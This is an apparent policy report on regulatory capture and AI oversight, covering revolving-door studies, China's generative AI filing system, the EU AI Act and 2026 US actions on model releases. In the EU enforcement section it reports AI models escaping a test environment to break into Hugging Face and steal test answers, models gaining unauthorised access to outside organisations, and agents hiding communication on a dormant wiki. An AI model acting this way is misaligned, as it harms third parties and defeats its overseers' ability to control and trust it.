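The difference in grant rates could still mean that these examiners were fair to future employers and too strict with everyone else. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this by counting how often later patents cited the ones the examiners had granted, a common but rough measure of an invention's importance. Patents granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards for them. But the patents these examiners granted to other firms received slightly more citations than those granted by their colleagues, so these examiners may have been better than average at the job when they had nothing to gain.

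Tabakovic and Wollmann regard the results as consistent with regulatory capture, but they found no evidence of explicit deals. An examiner may just avoid annoying people she hopes will hire her. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that bribery requires an agreement that a whistleblower can expose, while the revolving door can work through industry custom. Carpenter and Moss's test is hard to apply here because it requires the industry to have acted intentionally, and a law firm could benefit from an examiner's leniency without having asked for it.

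### Officials who were tougher before leaving

The prospect of a private job can also make an official stricter, because a law firm that defends companies against a regulator may want someone who has shown skill in prosecuting them. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested this on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American financial-market law. They followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms.

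SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher while in government. An increase in a firm's specialisation in this work from the middle of the range to the top quarter was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. The electricity commissioners in Leaver's model also wanted to look competent, but did so by avoiding complaints.

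Able lawyers might win both tougher outcomes and better jobs without changing their behaviour. deHaan and colleagues argue against this explanation because lawyers who left for less specialised firms were not tougher in the same way. They also found some signs of favouritism, with weaker enforcement on a few measures when the lawyer worked in Washington or joined a firm with many former SEC staff.

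The study covers only cases the SEC had already decided to bring. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could help it more by dropping an investigation, and the SEC does not publish the names of those it investigates but never charges. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, did not dispute the findings but said in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* that no single study could track every effect of the revolving door.

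In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) looked for a similar pattern among bank regulators, using about 34,000 career histories from a professional networking website. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should have left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. Instead, more left, and even more people joined the regulatory agencies. The researchers suggest that officials gain valuable expertise by enforcing difficult rules, then use it to get jobs at banks. Such officials might favour rules that are stricter or more complicated than the public needs, which would push a regulator toward overcaution.

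Lucca and colleagues call their test naive, and it cannot rule out favours to particular banks. Banks under investigation need more experts, so they may hire more regulators when enforcement is strict, however those regulators behaved in office. The patent study is a better test of favouritism because it links each decision to the firm that later hired the examiner. But its result may not apply to regulators whose future employers value a reputation for toughness.

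Officials may also favour the firms they came from. Texas McCombs' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* describes research by Matthew Kubic, Sara Toynbee and Rui Silva, who found that SEC staff reviewing companies' financial statements were less likely to flag errors if the company's auditor was their former employer. deHaan and colleagues had found no consistent difference for SEC lawyers who came from private law firms, but they had far fewer cases to examine. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reviews the research and concludes that the revolving door can be desirable at one agency and harmful at another.

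Federal law already makes some bank regulators wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Longer waits would weaken the incentive to please a future employer, but they could also deter able people from government work. Agencies already struggle to keep such people. Lucca and colleagues estimate that 88% of the bank regulators who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Those with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than their colleagues.

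## China's registration of generative AI services

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to complete a government filing before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, called China the first and only country to require a licence of this kind. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), began by regulating online content, and its AI rules still focus on the content that models generate.

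### Which services must register

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A service needs a security assessment and a filing before release only if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a description broad enough to cover any general chatbot. The rules don't cover models that a company uses internally or offers only to other businesses. Unlike the Biden order, which set its threshold by computing power, China's rules depend on the audience, so a modest public chatbot may have to file while a far more capable model inside a company does not.

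A generative AI service in China stays off the market until its registration is complete, even though the Chinese word for the procedure means "filing", which suggests only a notification. Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot, for example, opened fully to the public only after the government approved it, according to *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024).

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that companies file the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. The central CAC then completes the service filing. An app that simply calls a model someone else has filed needs only a registration with the local office.

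### The tests

A company applies by submitting a report on its own safety assessment. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the first standard for that assessment in 2024. In November 2025, a national standard replaced it, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes the national standard as the de facto benchmark for registering a large model.

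The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, individual rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31, plus 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The company updates these questions every month.

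| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

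Before collecting data from a website or other source, the company must also check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

The requirement in the last row of the table stops a company from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. The questions a general model should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model has to discuss politics in terms the government accepts.

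Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the 2025 standard, much as American oil companies wrote many of the rules for offshore drilling. Under TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a company could assess itself or hire an outside assessor, and three responsible managers had to sign the report. A company that missed a requirement could say so and explain how it planned to meet it, which left officials to decide how much the failure mattered. CAC teams have also audited models themselves, focusing strongly on politically sensitive questions, according to a paper by Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan for the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

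### 1,245 filings and no published refusals

The first approvals came at the end of August 2023, about two weeks after the rules took effect. The table combines totals from Cui (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Period | New filings | Average per month | Total at end of period |
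|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August to December 2023 | 64 | 14 | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 748 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 50 | 1,245 |

Local offices had also registered 955 apps by the end of October 2026. Singer and Sheehan cite the rise from 64 filings in 2023 to 238 in 2024 as a sign that the CAC had become more confident it could control models' output. But the rules applied for only four and a half months of 2023, so the monthly rate rose by less than half, and the larger increases came later.

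The CAC announces only completed filings. It does not publish refusals, the number of applications, or the changes it asked companies to make, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. A rise in completed filings could mean a more lenient regulator, more applicants, or better-prepared ones.

Little is known about waiting times either. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average wait to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A model stays current for 10 to 15 months, so a two-month wait takes up between an eighth and a fifth of that time. Other provinces may be slower, and the figure may not include the time companies spend preparing.

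Foreign companies may face a longer wait. China approved Apple's AI features in July 2026, more than a year and a half after their American launch, with Baidu and Alibaba as the reported local partners (Tate 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). Finding those partners may explain much of the gap. The regulator was also not the only cause of delay, since by early November Apple had still not released the features on Chinese iPhones and planned to do so in December (EconoTimes 2026, *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops*).

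Local governments have reasons to approve services quickly. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presents the city's share of national filings, then 30%, as an achievement. By late October the city had 325 filings, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). American state bank supervisors were lenient when their local economies were weak, and officials who compete to attract AI companies could face similar pressure. But the national office still has to complete each filing.

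### Strict about speech, quiet about other dangers

Officials were strict about chatbots even before the Measures took effect. Zhang recounts that in early 2023 they told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT, and that Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store that summer. A forbidden answer about Taiwan or Tiananmen is easy to recognise and trace to the service that gave it, so an official who had cleared that service would be easy to blame.

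This strictness need not result in refused products. The company changes its model until the answers are acceptable, and the service then counts as an approval. Users lose the answers they would otherwise have had, and the filing totals do not measure that loss.

Whether this is overcaution depends on what counts as harm. Carpenter suggests judging a regulator by its statute. By that standard the CAC is doing its job, because the Measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". But the standard is little help here, since anyone who thinks people benefit from accurate political information would conclude that the law itself requires too many refusals.

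The evidence on other dangers points toward laxity. In its 2024 document, TC260 told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or be used to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The requirements and risk list in the 2025 standard do not mention these dangers. The change may have made little practical difference, since the earlier clause set no test and a question about weapons could still fall under terrorism. But the tests check whether a model's answers are acceptable, not whether it could find flaws in software or help a novice make a pathogen. *AI Model Registries* (2024) found that China's registry was mainly for managing effects on public opinion, and that neither it nor its Western counterparts gave governments enough information about the capabilities and security of frontier models.

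Some work on these risks happens outside the registry. Sixteen Chinese companies announced voluntary safety commitments around the time DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. The CAC might also run undisclosed tests for dangerous abilities.

### From draft to final text

The CAC's first draft of the Measures, in April 2023, was much stricter than the version it issued in July. The draft made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of everything their models generated, which no developer could guarantee. The final text requires them only to take suitable steps toward accuracy. It also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced illegal content, let companies warn users who broke the rules instead of cutting them off, and added the exemption for services not offered to the public.

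Baidu, which had released a limited version of Ernie Bot a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for changes, as did other large companies. This is some evidence of corrosive capture, because the industry sought weaker rules and got them. It is harder to show that the changes went against the public interest. Legal scholars and researchers asked for many of the same changes, and a rule that nobody can obey lets officials punish any company they choose. The government also had its own reasons for wanting AI to grow. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, signed the final Measures directly after the CAC.

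### Why China swings between strict and lenient periods

Singer and Sheehan divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods. They argue that China's leaders loosen control when they think the country is behind in technology and its economy is weak, and tighten it when they feel secure about both.

| Period | Position as leaders saw it | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up in AI, with growth around 6.5% | Heavy investment and few rules |
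| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong in facial recognition, with growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies and the first algorithm registry |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT, with growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softened rules for generative AI |
| Since early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek, but with a weak economy | Mixed |

The first period suggests that confidence in technology affects regulation more than growth does, because the economy was doing well and the state still regulated little. The evidence is thin, since the AI products of the time also gave officials less to regulate, and four periods are too few to separate the two causes. The Carnegie Endowment paper also gives a different reason for the easing after 2022. A chatbot gives each answer to one person, so an occasional slip threatens the party less than a post that millions of people share.

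Zhang puts more weight on how the Chinese state works. The government makes AI policy but also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so she thinks it has little commitment to restraining them. She sees the softened Measures largely as a signal to officials and investors that the people in government who favoured growth had prevailed, after the crackdown had wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of Chinese technology companies. A signal to tighten regulation can spread just as fast. After regulators stopped Ant Group's share sale in November 2020, agencies responsible for banking, competition, data and education all took action against large technology companies. In her book *High Wire*, Zhang develops this into a model of the main players and their incentives, which Hendrix (2024) introduces in *How China Regulates Tech* as a "dynamic pyramid model".

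Singer and Sheehan describe the requirements that followed the final Measures as still highly burdensome, while Zhang says the Measures offer the Chinese public little protection. Both could be right, because a company can spend heavily on filtering political content without making its product much safer in other ways. Sheehan has also argued that the United States could learn from China's practice of writing narrow rules and revising them.

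They also differ on what would bring stricter control. Singer and Sheehan think success in AI could be enough. Zhang warns that lenient rules could fall behind the technology and lead to accidents or even disasters. She wrote before DeepSeek's success and thought that harms such as job losses and misinformation did not yet threaten political stability. Sheehan writes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that the dangers of advanced AI are rising on Beijing's list of priorities but remain tied to competition against other countries.

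Events since 2025 do not clearly favour either account. The CAC has accepted filings faster than ever while adding new rules, and the authorities have tightened control over the people who build the models, reportedly requiring some DeepSeek employees to hand in their passports.

### Labels, companions, agents and open models

Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data. In April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI companions, which treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right, according to the University of Cologne. The rules took effect in July. The CAC's notice for September and October includes one AI companion service and three services that run on phones. For services that run on phones, the 2025 standard requires a safety module on the device that checks the model's output and keeps logs.

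Much of the enforcement happens after release. By July 2026, a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The registry held about 1,840 services and apps at the end of August, based on figures in Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), so thousands of the offending products must have been unregistered, though some may not have needed to file.

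Agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, fit the system poorly. An agent could delete files or send money without producing a forbidden sentence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the Chinese rules cover training data, models and outputs but "agents not at all", although the service provider can still be liable for what an agent does.

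A company that only publishes a model's files for anyone to download and run may not count as a provider, because the standard defines a provider as someone offering a service to the public. A company that also runs a public chatbot on the same model still has to file it. The 90% test applies to the model's answers before any filtering, so some of the political training is likely to remain in the version people download. But users can retrain that version, and the CAC has no practical control over copies abroad.

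The 2025 standard leaves it to companies to repeat their own safety assessments after an important update. In a note on its translation of the standard, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions how far officials can enforce the stricter requirements while companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. A broader AI law has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission called for faster work on it, but China had not passed one as of October.

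## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers systems ranging from chatbots to recruitment software, but it does not require a company to get permission before releasing a frontier model. If European officials do nothing, the model goes on sale and stays on sale, whereas a Chinese chatbot has to wait until its filing is complete. The Act comes closer to approval regulation for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, although the company usually checks its own compliance.

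### Who checks what

A company that sells a high-risk system must test it, manage its risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee it. Before the sale it must also complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets these requirements. For software used in hiring, schools, credit scoring or policing, the company assesses its own system and signs a declaration. For AI that identifies people by their faces or other physical features, an outside assessor must do the assessment unless the company has followed official technical standards. AI inside a product such as a medical device generally goes through whatever assessment the product already needs. Governments appoint the outside assessors, called notified bodies, and manufacturers pay them.

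Self-assessment gives companies more freedom than Boeing had under delegated certification, because a national authority might not look at a company's assessment unless something goes wrong.

A company can also decide that its system isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow task. In 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to stop requiring such companies to register their systems. Legislators restored the requirement, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*, so outsiders can at least see who has claimed the exemption.

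Under separate rules, makers of general-purpose models must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Biden order. Their makers must notify the European Commission, test the models, protect them from theft, report serious incidents and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among those risks.

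The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the office can use in turn. It can demand documents, then evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and finally order the company to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

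The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### Products that reached Europe late

Critics who think Europe is overcautious often cite AI products released there months later than elsewhere. Britain is a useful comparison because it left the EU in 2020 but kept nearly the same data-protection law.

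| Product | First release | Britain | Most of the EU | Law behind the delay, as companies or regulators explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | July 2023 | May 2024 | No specific law |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | October 2024 | March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
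| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | February 2025 | No specific law |

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models did not yet apply, so they cannot have directly caused these delays. Companies may have been cautious in anticipation, but they mostly cited other laws. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the EU on the same day as elsewhere, five days after the duties began. Bard and Claude reached Britain without delay, which suggests that the wording of data-protection law does not fully explain the delays in the EU. How regulators applied the law probably mattered more.

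Companies have reasons to exaggerate the effect of laws they dislike. Apple was campaigning against the Digital Markets Act when it blamed the law for delaying Apple Intelligence in Europe. The update that brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, which would have taken time anyway. Because these are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, they show that European regulation can delay useful products, but not how often it does.

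Italy had given companies an early reason to be careful. At the end of March 2023 its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form people could use to object to the use of their data.

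In a study of more than 8,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the suspension cut Italians' output by about half for two working days, after which it recovered. Use of tools to get round the block rose. Their later study of more than 36,000 users found that experienced programmers did worse at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly did better. The suspension therefore probably did little direct harm. Its effect on other companies' launch plans could have been larger, but nobody has measured it.

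Compliance costs are a better argument against the AI Act itself. In 2021 the Commission estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an AI system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. But a company with no quality-management system would have to spend another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, which could be more than its only product was worth. A large firm can spread that cost over many products, which makes entry-barrier capture a risk.

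The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of the Act, put its total cost at €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's figures replied that the think tank had applied worst-case costs to many systems the Act would barely affect. All these figures are forecasts. The EU has since conceded in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that the burden was "heavier than expected", and it blamed technical standards and national authorities that were not ready in time.

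### Lobbying over general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. In 2022, OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament proposed binding duties for the makers of general-purpose models.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing those duties with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had campaigned against strict rules. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister who held shares in the company. The governments also had their own reason to help the developers, because they wanted European companies to catch up with American ones.

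The campaign only partly succeeded. The final Act contains binding duties and fines, but it reserves the strictest duties for the largest models and lets companies rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The industry won weaker rules than Parliament had wanted, but they were stronger than the Commission's original proposal. Whether this looks like capture depends largely on whether a researcher uses Parliament's position or the Commission's proposal as the public-interest benchmark.

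Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, with comments from almost 1,000 participants. Two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model makers had private workshops with the drafters while most other participants had far less access. Successive drafts also moved some risks, including large-scale discrimination, from the list companies must assess to a list they should consider. But the companies had knowledge the drafters needed, so the workshops could have been sensible consultation as well as influence.

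The code appeared in July 2025, about ten weeks late. Under its safety chapter, a company tests a model before release and sends the AI Office a report. The company also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which is a large concession from a regulator. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a suitable evaluator.

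Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Christoph notes that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information. That gives them a reason to sign, but it also means the AI Office may look less closely at companies that have promised to follow the code.

### The digital omnibus

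In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. The high-risk rules were due to begin in August 2026, and the technical standards companies would use to meet them were unfinished. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that this timetable was widely considered unworkable for industry. Parliament approved the amendments in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). They became law in July, days before the old deadline.

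| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
| AI Office's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | No change |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI tools for making sexual deepfakes | None | December 2026 |

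Some postponement was reasonable because, without standards, a careful company could have spent heavily on compliance and still not known whether it had done enough. But a 16-month delay leaves people unprotected from faulty hiring or credit software, and few of them will know that AI had anything to do with their rejection.

Industry lobbying is clearer in the dispute over products. Manufacturers wanted the Act to exempt AI in twelve product sectors that already had safety laws, and most of Parliament agreed. Caroli recounts that most national governments were unsympathetic until the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, personally lobbied them and the Commission. France and Italy then moved toward Germany's position. Only machinery left the Act's direct control. The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the machinery rules, and whether the change weakens safety depends on those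 requirements.

The omnibus also made smaller reductions to companies' obligations. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. They also provide less information when they register a system. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, expects this to make it harder for campaigners to track AI across countries (*AI Omnibus analysis*, 2026).

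Legislators added the ban on deepfake tools to the Commission's proposal after Grok, xAI's chatbot, generated millions of sexual deepfakes the previous winter. The same law therefore became stricter where victims could recognise themselves in a picture but looser where people had no way of knowing they were at risk. This fits the theory that traceable harm pushes governments toward caution.

Legislators postponed the high-risk rules before any authority had enforced them, so they had evidence about how hard it was to prepare but none about whether regulators would be overcautious or lax. Caroli judges that the Act's core requirements remain substantively unchanged, so the law is still demanding on paper. But companies will not have to meet most of the requirements for high-risk systems until the end of 2027.

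### Thirty-six people

The AI Office's unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff shortly before its powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is fewer than the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, which was itself understaffed. Pour Demain, a think tank that favours strong AI safety rules, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

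A panel of 60 independent scientists can help the AI Office. The omnibus also requires the Commission to provide adequate resources and lets the office inspect companies on site, but it gives the office more systems to supervise. In an open letter in November, Pour Demain, other campaign groups and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties still rely on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' test results and use of computing power (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

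The AI Office also works on AI innovation and adoption, so it both promotes and regulates an industry, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

### Requests, threats and no fines

The European Commission said before August that it would continue to rely mainly on "technical compliance dialogues", which it calls its "first tool of choice". In these private discussions, officials ask about a company's safety practices and suggest improvements. The dialogues may fix problems quickly, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are productive or whether officials are deferring to the company.

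The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright. Some developers received none because officials had already been in close contact with them.

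Several incidents made it hard for the Commission to stay in the background. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were taking a test of hacking ability and broke in to steal the answers (Arnold and Llerena 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. In September a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

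In October the AI Office sent both companies questions about the incidents because it had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office sent more questions in November, including how many incidents there had been and whether they had affected anyone in the EU.

By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or restricted a model, which is weak evidence of laxity after only four months. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X within months and then took about two years to impose a fine. But a case that slow against an AI developer would probably end after the model had become obsolete.

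### Which incidents count

Makers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice adds deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have criticised many of the terms as vague.

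OpenAI's agents exposed a gap in this definition. For two months in 2026 they used a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it misalignment, meaning that the agents had acted in ways nobody intended. It later filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any did. Reporting also depends on the company knowing about an incident, and outside researchers discovered this one.

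The break-in at Hugging Face also showed that the duty to report may not cover incidents caused by unreleased models. The duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and the Act exempts research. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal one it had never released. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about it, but a company that wanted to keep a similar incident quiet would have an arguable legal excuse, even though its unreleased models may be its most dangerous.

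Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If it opens a case, it will have to establish how far the research exemption protects a company whose model attacks someone outside the laboratory.

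## US government intervention in AI model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two new models and persuaded OpenAI to delay a third. Officials relied on private requests and on export controls, which normally govern what companies may sell abroad. No American law requires a company to get approval before releasing an AI model, and President Trump had just signed an order that expressly avoided creating such a requirement.

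### The order of 2 June

On his first day back in office, President Trump cancelled the Biden order's requirement that developers report safety tests. His officials became more worried in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos models proved unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Trump was due to sign a new order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly did so after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, allows up to 30.

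*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work and consult the Commerce Department and White House advisers. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order does not provide for tests of other dangers, such as help with making biological weapons.

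A developer that stays out of the framework faces no penalty under the order, and its model goes on sale unless officials act. The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This means only that the section creates no new power to license models. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

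### CAISI

Much of the government's technical knowledge of frontier models is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. When the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to ExecutiveGov.

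Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI has about $15 million this year. That is roughly 2% of what the FDA spent reviewing new drugs in 2008. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models credit the British institute with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none, though CAISI may have reported some privately.

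Developers do not have to submit models to CAISI or act on its findings, and the office has struggled to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to Lutnick about the turnover in an August letter.

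In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the new order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republicans objected too. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, argues that CAISI's published work helps American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

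The pause was partial. CAISI's page at NIST, its parent agency, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released on 16 June. In July, CAISI and the British institute published findings on Kimi K3. Both models are Chinese, so these reports do not help outsiders judge what the government did about American models that summer.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic says the US government, the British institute and private testers helped it look for ways round Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

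At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter directing it to cut off every foreign national's access to both models. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the directive covered foreigners living there, including Anthropic's employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes that the directive made no exception for citizens of allied countries. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

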